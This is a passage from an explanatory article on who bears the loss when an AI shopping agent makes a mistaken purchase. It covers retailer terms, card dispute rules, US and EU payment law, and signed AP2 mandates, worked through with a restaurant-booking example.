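Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), which the American retailer updated on 22 March, similarly state that purchases by an agent the customer has authorised are "considered transactions authorized by you". The rule covers only agents that both the customer and Target have approved, and the terms prohibit all others.

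According to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026), customers are responsible even if the assistant makes a mistake, but Target's terms are less clear. One sentence treats an agent's actions as the customer's if they fall "within the scope of your approved permissions". Another, about purchases, omits that condition. Customers must promptly report anything outside the permissions they gave, and Target promises to judge disputes by those permissions, the evidence of authorisation and the law. A customer therefore has a much stronger argument if the agent broke a recorded limit than if it made a poor choice within the limits.

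**Card disputes have no category for an agent that bought the wrong thing.** TinyFish found that Visa's public categories are still fraud, authorisation errors, processing errors and consumer disputes, so a customer has to fit the complaint into one of these. Fraud is a poor fit because the customer did authorise the agent. Visa also has a programme that helps merchants show that a cardholder took part in a purchase disputed as fraud.

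In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised transfers from their bank accounts. But Goodwin explains that a transfer counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent the means to pay, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price, and considers such cases a gap that no regulator has addressed.

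Credit cards give consumers more grounds for dispute. Under Regulation Z, a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice, and warns that some customers who simply regret a purchase will claim it wasn't delivered as agreed. A large chain can pass the loss by contract to the company behind the agent, but a small restaurant probably can't.

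Ana lives in the EU, where the second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. If she denies having consented, her bank can't rely solely on the record that her card was used, and it normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. EU rules also require strong authentication, tied to the exact amount and payee, for many online payments. A closed mandate that Ana signs herself fits this requirement well, but an open mandate fits less well because she signs it before anyone knows the final amount and, in some cases, the payee.

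These rules don't help if Ana validly approved the payment and the agent chose badly. EU consumer law may help, because it lets people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. If an agent buys the wrong coat, the buyer can send it back without proving what the agent was told to do. But this right doesn't cover catering or leisure services booked for a specific date, which probably include Ana's table booking. If so, she would have to rely on the restaurant's own promise of a refund, which lasts until Friday noon.

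Applied to her deposit, the rules would probably lead to these results:

| Ana's complaint | What the signed documents would show | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "I never approved this agent." | No valid mandate from her | Her bank or the restaurant |
| "The agent paid 80 euros." | The final payment exceeds her signed limit. | A company that should have rejected it, though AP2 doesn't settle which |
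| "The restaurant has booked me for Sunday." | The restaurant's signed checkout is for Saturday. | The restaurant |
| "The agent chose Sunday." | Every signature is valid, and no limit mentioned the day. | Ana, unless the restaurant refunds her or she has a claim against the agent's maker |

Goodwin considers the last kind of dispute, between a user and the agent's provider, to be the real risk. No American statute settles these disputes, so courts would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Following a card network's rules doesn't protect the provider from a user's claim.

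### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature can show that Ana's key approved a text, and a log can show a tap on "Pay 60 euros", but neither can show that she read what was on the screen. The law firm advises providers to record what the customer reviewed and under what conditions, because a ticked box isn't enough.

A signature also doesn't show that the agent understood the user. Mastercard gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is asked for pants, applies the British meaning and orders underwear. The signed documents could still be consistent with one another, so a reviewer would need the customer's own words to find the mistake. According to Massar, the first version of AP2 helped by storing the agent's restatement of the request next to the structured limits. The mandate fields in version 0.2 have no place for a restatement, so the agent's log has to preserve requests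 such as "Move the dinner to Saturday".

Some mistakes break requirements that nobody thought to write down. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight matching every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller never asked for enough time to make the connection, because a human assistant wouldn't need to be told. More detailed limits would catch this mistake, but users can't list everything they take for granted. Showing Ana the final booking is a better check, which is a good reason to use open mandates only when she can't be reached.

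### Messages, bookings and deletions

AP2's documentation describes its method of authorisation separately from payments and allows others to define new kinds of mandate. Much of it could carry over: a screen that works without a language model, limits the user signs in advance, a final action linked to those limits, and a signed receipt. Each new use needs someone besides the agent to check the mandate before acting:

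| Action | Who could check the mandate | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging three friends | The messaging service | A way to take back a message that a friend has read |
| Booking or cancelling a table without a payment | The restaurant | An outside party that can settle a dispute |
| Deleting photos | The phone's operating system or the cloud service | A way to restore them once the trash is empty |

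For messages, Ana could sign a list of three recipients, and the service could refuse to deliver to anyone else. It would have to check the list, but it has little reason to do so today because it loses nothing when a message is wrongly sent. Restaurants have more reason to check cancellations, because a customer who denies having cancelled may turn up on Friday and expect a table. For photos stored only on Ana's phone, a signature adds little to the operating system's normal confirmation, because no other company needs proof.

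Unlike a signed document, the payment network can decide which agents may take part, issue tokens that work only where they should, keep its own records and return money after a mistake. AP2's samples also include purchases through x402, a method of paying with stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money. FBT Gibbons notes that x402 payments settle instantly and that customers have no right to reverse them. Even if Ana signed the same 60-euro limit and the same code checked it, she would have to ask the restaurant for her money back if the agent booked the wrong table.
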